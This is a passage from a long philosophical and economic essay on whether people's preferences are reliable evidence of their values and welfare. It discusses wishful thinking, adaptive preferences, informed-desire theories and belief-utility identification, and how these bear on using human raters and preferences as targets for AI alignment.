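Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient starts with even odds that the cause is serious and reads ten equally good reports of cases like hers. Each report should double the odds in the direction it points. Six point to a serious cause and four to a harmless one, so a fair reader ends with odds of 4 to 1 that the cause is serious, a probability of 0.80. The patient accepts all four welcome reports but finds an excuse to dismiss three of the six unwelcome ones. She counts three against four, so she puts the probability at 0.33.

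The gap between them widens if both read the same twenty reports, in the same proportions as before. The fair reader counts twelve against eight and raises their estimate to 0.94, while the patient counts six against eight and lowers theirs to 0.20.

Information can still help if it is one-sided enough. In this example, additional reports mislead the patient if fewer than two-thirds of them point to a serious cause. If more than two-thirds do, they eventually convince her that the cause is serious, though more slowly than they would convince a fair reader. Information that is difficult to dismiss, such as a clear scan of her own body, would help more than additional leaflets. So even when a person had the facts, an observer needs to know how she handled them before treating her preference as good evidence.

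### Informed preferences as what welfare consists in

On a rival view, being well off consists in getting what one prefers, so preferences do more than indicate welfare. The simplest version counts every preference a person actually has, including those that rest on mistakes. The version at the other extreme counts only the preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a position in between, which counts only the reasonably consistent preferences a person is able to form from accurate information and careful judgement.

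Henry Sidgwick had explored a similar idea in *Methods of Ethics*, where he considered what a person would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. He noticed that even then her choice might be bad on the whole because of what accompanied it or followed from it.

Hausman and McPherson object that preferring one thing to another never makes the first better for a person, whatever conditions one puts on the preference. Fumagalli replies that a defender of the informed view need not list everything that makes a life go well. Satisfying an informed preference could improve a life in different ways on different occasions, for instance through the satisfaction a person feels when she learns she got what she wanted. Fumagalli grants that philosophers argue over some cases, such as preferences about matters remote from a person's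 own life, but adds that other theories of welfare also have disputed cases.

That is a fair defence against the charge that the view has problems that other views don't. It is weaker support for the claim that an informed preference for health, rather than health itself, makes a person better off. The dispute is hard to settle with examples because well-informed people mostly prefer things that are good for them on either view.

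An observer faces much the same task whichever side is right. On Fumagalli's view, the patient's choice is only evidence of the preference she could form from accurate information and careful judgement. Motivated belief weakens it as evidence of that preference too. Fumagalli argues that economists can often work out informed preferences by combining several sources. They can check whether people choose consistently across different descriptions of the same options, track their eyes to see which options they looked at, and ask factual questions to test whether they understood the problem.

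The economist Douglas Bernheim, whose method Fumagalli uses as an illustration, counts a choice as a mistake only if the person understood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding. This test can identify the mistake of a patient who ignores a clear scan, but not that of a patient whose ache could be harmless or serious, because her belief that it is harmless doesn't conflict with any information available to her. Wishful thinking is easiest when the evidence is ambiguous, so the test is weakest in the cases where an observer most needs it.

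Fumagalli also argues against the evidential view directly. Its defenders claim not to need a theory of welfare, but without one it is hard to show that preferences are reliable evidence of welfare. Hausman acknowledges that people often fail to meet his conditions, but he thinks common knowledge, such as that health and happiness usually make lives better, is enough for now. Fumagalli answers that such generalities don't help in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree. This seems right, but Fumagalli also accepts that working out informed preferences usually depends on assumptions about what welfare is. Both views therefore need some judgements of value to infer welfare from choices.

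### Preferences that adapt to what is available

If a country bars girls from secondary school and most of them say they don't want to go, an official who takes preferences as evidence of welfare will conclude that the ban does them little harm. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed preferences of this kind in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. An *adaptive preference* is one that has changed to fit what a person can get, through a process she neither chose nor noticed.

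The fox may have changed his belief or his taste. If he has persuaded himself that ripe grapes are sour, he has an ordinary motivated belief, which tasting the grapes might correct. If he knows they are sweet but has stopped caring for sweet things, he has no false belief to correct, so even the strictest requirement that preferences be informed would not rule his out. Mill's argument is open to the same problem. He wrote that each person desires his own happiness "so far as he believes it to be attainable", which suggests that people who lose hope of some part of happiness may stop wanting it, and desire would then be missing as evidence where the loss was greatest.

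A defender of preferences can reply that adapting is often sensible. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted to what she can do, and it would be strange to tell her that she doesn't really value teaching. Elster himself distinguished people who deliberately shape their wants to fit their limits from people whose wants change without their noticing. That distinction helps, but applying it requires knowing how a preference came about, because people in both groups may state the same preference.

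An observer can sometimes test whether people lack interest in something because it is unavailable by making it available. If a school opens and girls who had shown no interest enrol, their earlier lack of interest was poor evidence of what school was worth to them. If they stay away, the observer still cannot be sure, because a preference may outlast the conditions that produced it.

Preferences can still be evidence of value after people adapt to a restriction. The girls' choice between two subjects they can study at home may be good evidence of which one suits them, but their preference about what the ban puts out of reach is unreliable. An official can allow for this by giving less weight to people's contentment with a restriction than to their choices among the options it leaves.

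### Preferences that evolution shaped

The previous objections apply to particular preferences, but an *evolutionary debunking argument* can apply to all preferences at once. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the reasoning with an example. A person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has grounds for it, because she would have held it whether or not it was true. In the terms used earlier for the rater's picks, her having the belief has a likelihood ratio of 1.

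The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped people's values to a significant extent, and that there is no reason to think knowing the truth about what is good helped anyone's ancestors have more children. She concluded that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people's values matched that truth. If she is right, people's preferences are no evidence of any value that exists independently of what they want, however many preferences are collected.

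This threatens more than wishful thinking does, because Street's argument also covers the judgements that anyone would use to check a preference.

One reply to Street is that natural selection seems to have produced some accurate preferences. Creatures that avoid injury and hunger leave more descendants, and injury and hunger are bad for those who suffer them. So evolution could have made some preferences accurate without selecting for accuracy. Street can answer that this reply assumes injury is bad, which is one of the judgements in question. The main disagreement is over whether she may exclude that judgement. People can't defend their values without using any value judgements, but they couldn't defend the reliability of their eyesight without using any of their senses either.

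Dale and Saad report related doubts about debunking arguments. Some philosophers think these arguments, if they worked, would undermine many beliefs besides moral ones. When an argument challenges a very large share of a person's beliefs, it may be more reasonable for her to reject the argument than to rebuild them all. More limited arguments are easier to accept. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution discredits egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. An argument like theirs leaves some values intact, which people can use to correct the rest.

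Street's own response is that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, because they are what a certain procedure would construct from the moral attitudes people actually have. Dale and Saad compare moral facts of this kind to etiquette. Nobody thinks that evolution or history could have given a whole society false beliefs about its own table manners, because different attitudes would have made different manners correct. Street's view protects preferences from the debunking argument but gives up the evidential view, because people's attitudes would help to make things valuable instead of indicating a value that was already there. A wishful thinker could still be wrong about the facts her attitudes depend on.

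Dale and Saad apply the argument to the *alignment problem*, the problem of making sure that highly capable AI systems act on appropriate values. Many technical proposals take human preferences as the target. This is attractive partly because social scientists know how to measure preferences and programs can learn them from data. Dale and Saad point out that a target that is easy to work with can still be the wrong one.

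If all human values were beyond repair, nobody could make a reasonable guess at a better target. Telling a system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not solve the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. Dale and Saad do not claim that the argument is sound. They imagine an engineer whose values are correct but whose evidence misleadingly suggests that a debunking argument succeeds. They say that, intuitively, she should not simply build those values into her system.

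Whether people's preferences are good enough evidence of value to guide an AI system depends on how wrong their values might be and on what the system can do. Dale and Saad think there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can affect only that user. If a system could shape the future of humanity, values that are only slightly off might still produce tolerable results, but a deeper error could be catastrophic.

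### Feelings as evidence about one's own values

People also try to work out their own values, not just those of others. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell start from how people talk about this. Someone may say that she thought she wanted a certain career but found it dull when she tried it, as though she had held a mistaken belief about her own values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain treats felt reward, the pleasant or unpleasant signal that an experience brings, as evidence about what a person values, and learns about those values much as it learns about anything else.

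Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tries it, enjoys the taste, and concludes that escamoles are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his opinion of them. When someone tells him that they are very healthy, he raises it again without any particular feeling, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that his built-in aversion to putting insects in his mouth would have produced the disgust whatever he valued, so he partly reverses the drop in his opinion that the disgust caused.

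Statisticians call the last step *explaining away*. Suppose rain wets a path on 30% of nights, a sprinkler independently does so on 30%, and nothing else ever does. On a morning when the path is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.30 / 0.51, or about 0.59. If the owner then learns that the sprinkler was on, the probability drops back to 0.30. The sprinkler accounts for the water, so the water is now evidence neither for rain nor against it.

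The health rater could reason in the same way. She feels relieved when she reads the reassuring answer, and might conclude that she values comfort above accuracy. If she remembers having had the same symptom, that could also explain her relief, so she should draw a weaker conclusion about her values. An outside observer who knows her medical history can make the same correction.

But she has to notice the other cause first. An aversion to insects is obvious, but a hope that has influenced what she read and which explanations came to mind may not be. People can also explain away a feeling because they want to be rid of it. Someone who would like to stop visiting a difficult relative may attribute her guilt to a strict upbringing when it reflects something she cares about. A person can dismiss a feeling as easily as the patient dismissed unwelcome reports, so it matters whether she would have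 looked for another cause if she had liked the feeling.

Steven Byrnes agrees that desires change as people learn and think, but he objects to describing this as learning *about* one's values. That description implies that there is a fact about what a person's values are, and that her beliefs gradually get closer to it. Byrnes doesn't think desires converge on any such thing.

Wentworth and Lorell answer that they are describing how the brain reasons, and that it may reason as though fixed values exist whether or not they do. They compare values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple isn't real, but a viewer can learn what it looks like and predict that a spot on its skin will still be there in a minute.

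If half the screen turns blue, the viewer will say that the screen has failed, not that the apple has turned blue. But without a real apple to compare it with, she could say either. Likewise, the man could treat his disgust at ant larvae as interference, or he could say that he values not eating insects. Both descriptions fit everything he has felt, so he can't use more feelings of the same kind to decide between them.

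Explaining away is still useful if Byrnes is right. A person can use it to infer that her present relief comes from a hope about her own health and not from a general liking for soothing answers. But an observer who combined ten years of her choices could not assume that they all reflected the same values, because her desires might have changed in that time. Whether reflection under ideal conditions would bring her earlier and later desires into agreement is also disputed.

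### What raters' judgements are for

How much this unreliability matters to an AI developer depends on why the developer asked for people's judgements. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence and exercising authority. The arguments above apply most directly to raters as evidence. Coyne recommends treating raters this way when the answer to a question does not depend on what anyone believes, such as whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine. The developer should then choose raters for their knowledge.

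Adding raters can strengthen evidence of this kind. According to a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. If each is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. In the earlier invented example, a rater who valued truth and had accurate beliefs picked the true answer with probability 0.8, and a wishful one did so with probability 0.3. With eleven raters, the majority would pick the true answer about 99% of the time if all were accurate and about 8% of the time if all were wishful.

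Developers often check their data by measuring how much raters agree. Coyne considers this a suitable check when raters are giving evidence about facts, because agreement suggests that they are converging on a real standard. But as Bacon warned, people can also agree because they share an error.

Other questions are about what a community thinks, such as whether it is offensive for a model to repeat offensive lyrics from a popular song. For these, Coyne recommends using a representative group of raters and recording how their answers split, since the developer wants to know that too. A feeling that most of the public shares belongs in the results of such a survey, but it becomes a source of error if the developer later treats those results as evidence that the words do no harm.

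Raters who extend the designers' judgement must meet a different standard, which is agreement with the designers. The designers can compare raters' answers with their own and drop raters who differ too much. This will remove a wishful rater if the designers judge the matter accurately, but if they share her hope, it will remove raters who don't.

Coyne thinks it is inappropriate to treat preferences as evidence of value when reasonable people still disagree and no independent standard can settle the matter. In those cases, either the designers should decide or a representative group of raters should have the authority to decide. The raters' authority comes from who they are and how the developer selected them.

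In one of Coyne's examples, representatives of the public decide whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won. Many people have strong wishes about that fact. A representative group might have authority over whether the model discusses the result, but its vote would be poor evidence of who won. A developer who asked raters only which response they preferred could not tell whether they had judged who won or whether the model should answer.

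Coyne therefore advises developers to have each quality judged separately, in a way that suits it. For the health question, doctors could judge whether an answer is accurate, and a representative group could judge whether its tone is kind. A member of the public who hoped the symptom was harmless would then have no say over the accuracy score. Someone would still have to decide how much kindness should count when it conflicts with accuracy. Coyne notes that any single training score already contains such a decision, and that developers can ask whether this decision, too, should be settled by designers, evidence or representatives.

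## Arguments over separating considered values from momentary preferences

Considered values can be defined as what a person would endorse after getting information and reflecting on it, but philosophers and economists disagree about how much information she needs, what kind of reflection counts, and who decides whether she has reflected properly.

Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette after dinner but wishes she didn't. When she thinks about the danger, she plays it down by reminding herself that her grandfather smoked until he was ninety. An observer who watches her light the cigarette learns her momentary preference, but not whether she would stand by it after reflection.

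### Wanting not to want

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that having desires about their own desires sets people apart from other animals. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a *first-order desire* as a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a *second-order desire* as a desire to have a first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a wish to be moved to act by a particular desire. Frankfurt used the term "unwilling addict" for someone like a smoker who wishes that something other than her craving moved her, but acts on the craving anyway. He contrasted her with a *wanton*, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

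In *The Primacy of the Passions*, Lenman (2018) builds an account of valuing on Frankfurt's idea, which was originally about free will. He argues that to value something is to endorse wanting it, wholeheartedly and stably. Lenman would take a pill that cured his mild short-sightedness but removed his taste for lemonade, though he would refuse one that removed his love of Britten's operas. If the smoker would gladly take a pill that removed her craving, she does not value smoking.

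Under Frankfurt's test, a smoker sorts her own desires into those she endorses and those she rejects. The test does not correct her beliefs, which is a weakness here because her belief about the risk of smoking affects which desires she rejects. If she persuades herself that smoking is nearly harmless, she may stop minding the craving, and the test will then count smoking among her values.

The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since it is only another desire. A smoker might wish to be rid of her craving merely because her colleagues look down on smokers. Lenman replies that people's first-order desires will always conflict. He wants, for example, to order every dish on the menu, stay slim and save money. People can't make those desires orderly, but they can arrive at a fairly coherent set of desires that they endorse.

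This is a good reason to rely on endorsed desires when making plans, since nobody can follow a plan with conflicting aims, but it is a weaker reason to think those desires are free of error. The smoker can make her desires coherent by giving up either cigarettes or her worry about them, and giving up the worry is easier.

### What a fully informed self would want

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt defined a rational desire as one that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments. Nobody praises or blames her or tells her what to value. Her ordinary ways of reacting stay the same, and the facts change her desires by changing how she feels.

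In Brandt's test, a smoker would picture diseased lungs whenever she reached for the packet. If her craving faded, the test would count it as irrational. But nicotine is addictive, so the craving might persist however often she did this, and the test would then count it as rational merely because it persisted.

In 1986, Peter Railton held that what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels unwell and longs for a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. Similarly, a fully informed smoker might still crave a cigarette while wanting her actual self to be free of the craving.

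Railton imagined a better-informed version of the person, with the same basic motives but corrected beliefs and reasoning. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that such theories are appealing because they make a person's good depend on something in herself, so it is less likely to be something she has no reason to care about. Loeb adds that nobody expects to become fully informed, but people can still ask what they would want if they were.

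This definition deals with the smoker's false belief, because a fully informed self would know the risk. Applying it is harder, because no one can interview the informed self and someone has to guess what it would want. If the smoker guesses, she will probably imagine an informed self who also thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### Whether one self can compare lives

In a review of Connie Rosati's work, Norlin (1995) calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor", who understands a person's possible lives intellectually and imaginatively. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) says the hope is for a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives one might lead, but she doubts that such a standpoint exists. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable.

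Some experiences exclude others, which makes it hard for an advisor to know what each of a person's possible lives is like. Suppose a smoker could either give up at thirty and hardly think about cigarettes again, or smoke with friends into old age. Part of what the first life is like is not missing cigarettes, and part of what the second is like is longing for one on a long flight. The advisor can't feel both at the same time. If she lives the lives one after the other, her memory of the first affects how she experiences the second. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would eventually have to recover the memories and compare them, and her personality at that point might favour one of the lives.

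Sobel discussed an Amish life, which gets part of its character from the person not having lived in other ways. He also worried that an advisor with vastly greater powers might see any ordinary life much as people see life after severe brain damage. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's view that the limits this approach removes help shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do".

A defender of informed preferences can answer that the smoker needs to compare only two lives, not every possible one, and many people who have given up smoking have experienced something like both. Their reports are useful, though, like the opera-goer, they have a motive to believe their effort was worthwhile. The objection is therefore much stronger against a single ranking of all possible lives than against comparisons between a few similar ones. But if the advisor needs only the relevant facts, someone has to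 decide which facts are relevant, and the smoker may think her grandfather's long life is one of them.

Rosati also questions whether the advisor's wishes have any authority. Norlin reports Rosati's argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Learning so much could turn the smoker into someone whose concerns mean nothing to her now. Rosati further objects that these theories identify a person with her current motives, even though her ideals may conflict with those motives.

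Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. The advisor would then take into account the smoker's ideal of not depending on anything. This answers the charge that the theory leaves ideals out, but it brings back Watson's question, because the ideal and the craving are now both motives and something has to give the ideal more weight.

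### Making judgements fit together

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that people start with the moral judgements they are most confident about and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise one or the other, and they continue until the judgements and principles fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. No judgement or principle is permanently fixed. People correct their own judgements, so the method needs no perfectly informed advisor.

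Rawls was writing about justice, but the smoker can use his method too. She believes that it is foolish to run a large risk for a small pleasure, and has told her son so about motorcycles. She also believes that her evening cigarette is fine. If smoking is a large risk, these beliefs conflict. She could resolve this by giving up the principle or no longer defending the cigarette. But she could also decide that the risk is small, and her beliefs would then fit together just as well.

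Rawls included a safeguard against this. He advised people to set aside judgements they make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The smoker gains from believing her cigarette is fine, so she should start from her judgement about motorcycles, which she doesn't ride. This defends against motivated belief more directly than anything in Frankfurt's test. But it depends on her noticing that she has something to gain, which is easy with cigarettes but may be hard when the benefit is feeling like a good parent or having been right all along.

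### Extrapolating what people would want

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed that a future AI system far more capable than people could work out their considered values for them. Under his proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, the system should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured further together and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on those wishes where they agree.

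In his simplest example, which is like that of Ben and the anchovies, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and the system should recognise that the diamond is what he wants.

The proposal combines several of the earlier ideas. Giving the smoker more knowledge would correct her belief about the risk, as Railton's test does. Making her more like the person she wishes to be would remove the craving, as Frankfurt's would. The system starts from people as they are now, including how they wish to change, and makes the corrections itself. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be cautious when its predictions varied widely, when a person's wishes contradicted one another, or when the result was too remote for the person's present self to understand.

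A machine that accurately predicts how the smoker would think if she reflected for longer will predict more motivated reasoning, even though the machine itself has no craving for nicotine. The designers could tell it to leave that reasoning out, but they would then need a way to distinguish her motivated reasoning from the rest, which is the original problem.

### When reflections end in different places

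The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value, but he argues that this may not yield a single answer. People don't have a fixed list of goals that could be left unchanged while their knowledge improved, so the way a person reflects helps determine which values she ends up with.

For example, the same information might lead someone to different values depending on the order in which she learns it. Suppose the smoker reads a memoir by a man dying of lung cancer, takes up running, and only later reads an essay in praise of small pleasures. If she had read the essay first, she might have found the memoir sad but irrelevant.

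Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She will believe it opened her eyes if she reads it, and think of it as a kind of brainwashing if she doesn't. Full information seems to require reading it, but she can't learn from any fact whether the change would be an improvement.

A person could use her present attitudes to choose a method of reflection. But she may be torn about methods as well, and relying on her present attitudes would put her current opinions about how to reflect beyond criticism. She could instead choose whatever method she would approve of after reflecting. That is circular, and too many methods would meet this test, because a process that changes what she values can also make her approve of the process.

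One reply is that different methods might produce much the same answer. Even if they don't, their answers may partly overlap. Carlsmith points out that few plausible paths would lead a person to devote her life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake whichever path she took. Most of the smoker's paths might likewise lead her to reject heavy smoking, but differ on whether she should have a cigar at a wedding.

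A more cautious reply is to reflect in small steps, continuing only if the person approves of each one. This protects her from sudden conversions but not from gradual drift, and she may have become a smoker through small steps that she approved of at the time.

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose which of their possible selves to listen to, and that in doing so they create their values as well as discover them. If he is right, an observer may be unable to determine the smoker's considered view of the cigar because the smoker doesn't have one yet.

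### Reflection by a motivated judge

Even agreement between different reflections could mislead, because the smoker reflects with the same mind that played down the risk. Suppose she reconsiders the risk once a month. If she believes it is small, she has a 5% chance of changing her mind. If she believes it is large, she has a 30% chance of finding a way to dismiss it. These figures are made up, but any similar pair has the same effect. Whatever she believes at the start, the probability that she believes the risk is small eventually settles at 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%.

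If a person's wish shaped her belief, a hundred copies of her, each reflecting alone, would mostly agree with one another, just as raters who share a wish do. Their agreement would not show that the belief was well considered, and neither would the fact that she still held it after years of thought.

Lenman notes that a test of a moral outlook means little unless it is sufficiently independent of that outlook. He also thinks that people can criticise some of their values only by relying on other values. This works well enough when mistakes are scattered, but motivated mistakes are not, because a smoker's wish can affect both her belief about the risk and the reasons she uses to check it.

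Checks that don't depend on her judgement can help her get the facts right. Records of how long smokers live are the same whether or not she wants a cigarette. Suppose a monthly breathing test shows damage to her lungs and raises the chance that she abandons the comforting belief from 5% to 50%. The probability that she holds it then settles at 0.30 / 0.80, or about 38%. It doesn't reach zero, because she still has to accept the result and can find fault with the machine.

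No instrument can measure how much ten more years of life matter compared with a daily pleasure, but a smoker can use judgements that her wish to smoke is unlikely to have affected. For example, someone could describe a product she has never used, with the same risks and similar pleasures, and ask whether she would advise a friend to take it up. If she says no, she needs a reason to treat cigarettes differently. Her answer still draws on her own values rather than someone else's.

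Other people's criticism can help in a similar way. Lenman describes moral inquiry as a conversation within a community, in which people have to engage with convictions they don't share. A smoker's fellow smokers might only reassure her, but a friend who has never smoked has no need to believe that cigarettes are safe and can tell her that one long-lived grandfather proves very little.

Critics have their own motives and values, though. Her husband may dislike the smell, and her doctor may care more about health than she does. They can show her that a belief is false or that her reasons are inconsistent. If they also decide for her how much pleasure is worth, the result is evidence of their values, not hers. When everyone shares a wish, such as that death is not the end, it may be hard to find a critic who doesn't have it.

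Outside checks can therefore break the circularity for factual beliefs, provided the person can't easily dismiss them. They are less useful for values, because they can show that one judgement conflicts with the person's others but not that the others are right.

### Setting aside suspect choices

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that relies on choices instead of reflection. They compare a person's choices across different circumstances, including ones that shouldn't affect how good the options are, such as the order in which she sees them. One option counts as better than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If a smoker throws her cigarettes away at breakfast and buys more after dinner, neither smoking nor abstaining counts as better for her.

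An economist can reach a verdict by setting aside choices where outside evidence, such as evidence about attention or memory, shows that the person misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, not because they want to be hit. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that cues a person associates with a drug can cause her to use it by mistake. If the sight of an ashtray has this effect on the smoker, an economist can set aside her choice after dinner and go by her choice at breakfast.

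Here the economist corrects for the smoker's errors, using evidence other than her own reflection. The method suits errors that occur only in some circumstances. But she may hold her belief about the risk at breakfast as well as after dinner. If it affects all her choices about smoking, setting aside the suspect ones leaves the economist with no choices from which to infer her preferences.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that economists who "purify" preferences in this way treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Removing the faults is supposed to reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But psychologists have not found such an agent, and there is no good reason to assume that it exists.

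They discuss a man in a cafeteria who takes whichever is at the front, cake or fruit. Even with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, he might still feel more like eating whichever he sees first. That would be odd, but it is not an error of reasoning, so removing his errors wouldn't reveal whether he "really" prefers cake. Similarly, the smoker might want cigarettes in the evening and not in the morning even if she reasoned perfectly. An economist who went by her morning choice would be deciding that her morning preferences count for more than her evening ones.

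Bernheim and Rangel's rule compares choices and doesn't require consistent preferences underneath. Where a smoker's choices conflict for no identifiable reason, the rule gives no verdict. This answers the charge that the basic rule assumes a rational agent inside her, but it means an economist needs evidence of a specific error before setting any choice aside. The critique also leaves room for correcting factual mistakes. If the smoker would stop once she accepted the evidence about lung disease, she is making a mistake by her own standards, whether or not she has an inner rational agent.

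### Whether preferences should be the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also believe that people form their preferences as they decide, and they conclude that AI developers should not treat preferences as the basic target of alignment. In their model, a person evaluates her options by several standards, weighs the results against one another if she can, and then acts. The smoker might judge a cigarette by health, pleasure, independence and companionship. Her choice reflects all four together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered or why. Playing down the danger distorts how she scores the cigarette for health, but it needn't change how much she cares about health.

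Sometimes weighing values doesn't produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. She may prefer neither without regarding them as equally good. A system that assigns each option a score must rank them anyway, and might then steer her towards an outcome she never judged to be better.

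They add that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, covers how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are worth having. They therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant. If the smoker asked whether her grandfather's long life showed that cigarettes were safe, a good assistant would presumably tell her it didn't, even though she would prefer to hear that it did, and leave the decision about smoking to her.

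Another of their suggestions, less helpful here, is to infer what people want from flawed decisions by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Decisions that follow longer deliberation would then get more weight. This makes sense when mistakes come from haste, but the smoker's mistake comes from wishful thinking, and she may have reached it through years of deliberation.

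The best defence of preferences as a target accepts that people derive most of them from something more basic. De Font-Reaulx argues that this makes them predictable. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it threatens health and other things that nearly everyone wants. On his account, the value a person places on an outcome is the reward she finds in the outcome itself plus the value of its expected effects. The value of each effect is how much it matters to her multiplied by how much she thinks the outcome changes its probability.

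Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 to a smoker, serious illness is worth −100, and she thinks smoking raises her chance of illness by 5 percentage points. Smoking is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her, so she smokes. If the true figure is 40 points, the system replaces her estimate with it and gets 10 − 40 = −30. This corrects one belief without changing what she cares about, and it doesn't require an inner rational agent or a view of all her possible lives.

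Separating considered values from momentary preferences is a good answer to the complaint that preferences are too crude, at least where a person can weigh her values against one another. With a smoker, it works only if the system can find out separately how much she enjoys smoking and how dangerous she thinks it is. If enjoying it more makes her think it is less dangerous, the two are hard to separate.

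Defenders of preferences can also point out that role-based standards come from people's judgements too. A committee that sets standards for assistants may include smokers, tobacco companies and doctors, each with something they would like to be true. Negotiation may expose their opposing wishes, but it can't remove a wish that every member shares. A standard that suits assistants in general can also be wrong for a particular user, and that user's preferences may be the first sign of it.

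The two targets are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another. An assistant could follow a standard of honesty when telling the smoker about the risk, and be guided by her preferences when she asks for help with what she has decided to do.

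## Mathematical results on telling beliefs and values apart

Economists and computer scientists have studied when an observer can tell a person's beliefs, such as a smoker's estimate of the risk, apart from the person's values. The observer usually can't do this from choices alone, however many there are, and wishful thinking is one of the hardest cases. Their results also show what extra information would help.

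### Why bets don't reveal beliefs

Write p(s) for the probability a person gives to a state of the world s, and u(s, x) for the utility to her of an outcome x in that state. Under expected utility theory, she picks the option with the highest total of p(s) × u(s, x) across the states, so only the product of the two numbers affects what she does. Suppose a second person has different probabilities p′ and different utilities u′, but for every state and outcome

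p(s) u(s, x) = p′(s) u′(s, x).

Two people who maximize expected utility will always choose alike if, for each outcome in each state, probability times utility is the same for both. Given one person, we can construct another with different beliefs by picking new nonzero probabilities for the states and dividing the original products by them to get the new utilities.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much, she will bet on his recovery whenever the winnings are more than three times the possible loss, since 0.1 × 3 is a third of 0.9 × 1. A woman who valued money equally in both cases would accept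 the same bets if she thought the chance was 25%. An observer might therefore accuse the wife of wishful thinking even though she thinks his chance is only 10%.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that money is worth the same in every state. That assumption is reasonable for a bet on a coin toss, but much less so when people care about the result, which is also when wishful thinking is likely. Tsakas considers research on motivated beliefs especially likely to make this kind of error. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

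Some theorists have replied that the problem doesn't matter, because every matching pair of probabilities and utilities predicts the same choices. This answer works for a shop that only wants to know what a customer will buy, but not for an adviser. If the wife overestimated her husband's chances, an adviser should urge her to bet less, but if she values money more when he is well, her bets are sensible.

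### A formula for motivated belief

Even if an observer knew exactly what a person believed, he would still have to work out how much of it came from her wishes. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* uses a formula for this based on work by Kovach in 2020:

belief in a state ∝ prior × likelihood × f(utility of that state).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each state, the person multiplies the three terms, then rescales the results to add up to one. The prior is how probable she thought the state was before seeing the evidence, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be in that state. The function f is positive and rises with utility, so it gives more weight to the states she would like. Without f, the formula is Bayes' rule, which the observer of the rater's picks used in odds form.

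Suppose a patient starts with even odds that a lump is harmless, then gets a test result that is four times as likely if the lump is serious. The odds that it is harmless should now be 1 to 4, a probability of 1/5. If f is three times as large for the harmless state, she instead believes the odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43.

A patient with no wish either way would also arrive at 3/7 if she started with odds of 3 to 1 that the lump was harmless. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* points out that the final belief is the same whether the distortion is in the prior or in the likelihood. An observer can't tell from one report whether a patient is wishful or had good grounds for optimism, such as several harmless lumps in the past.

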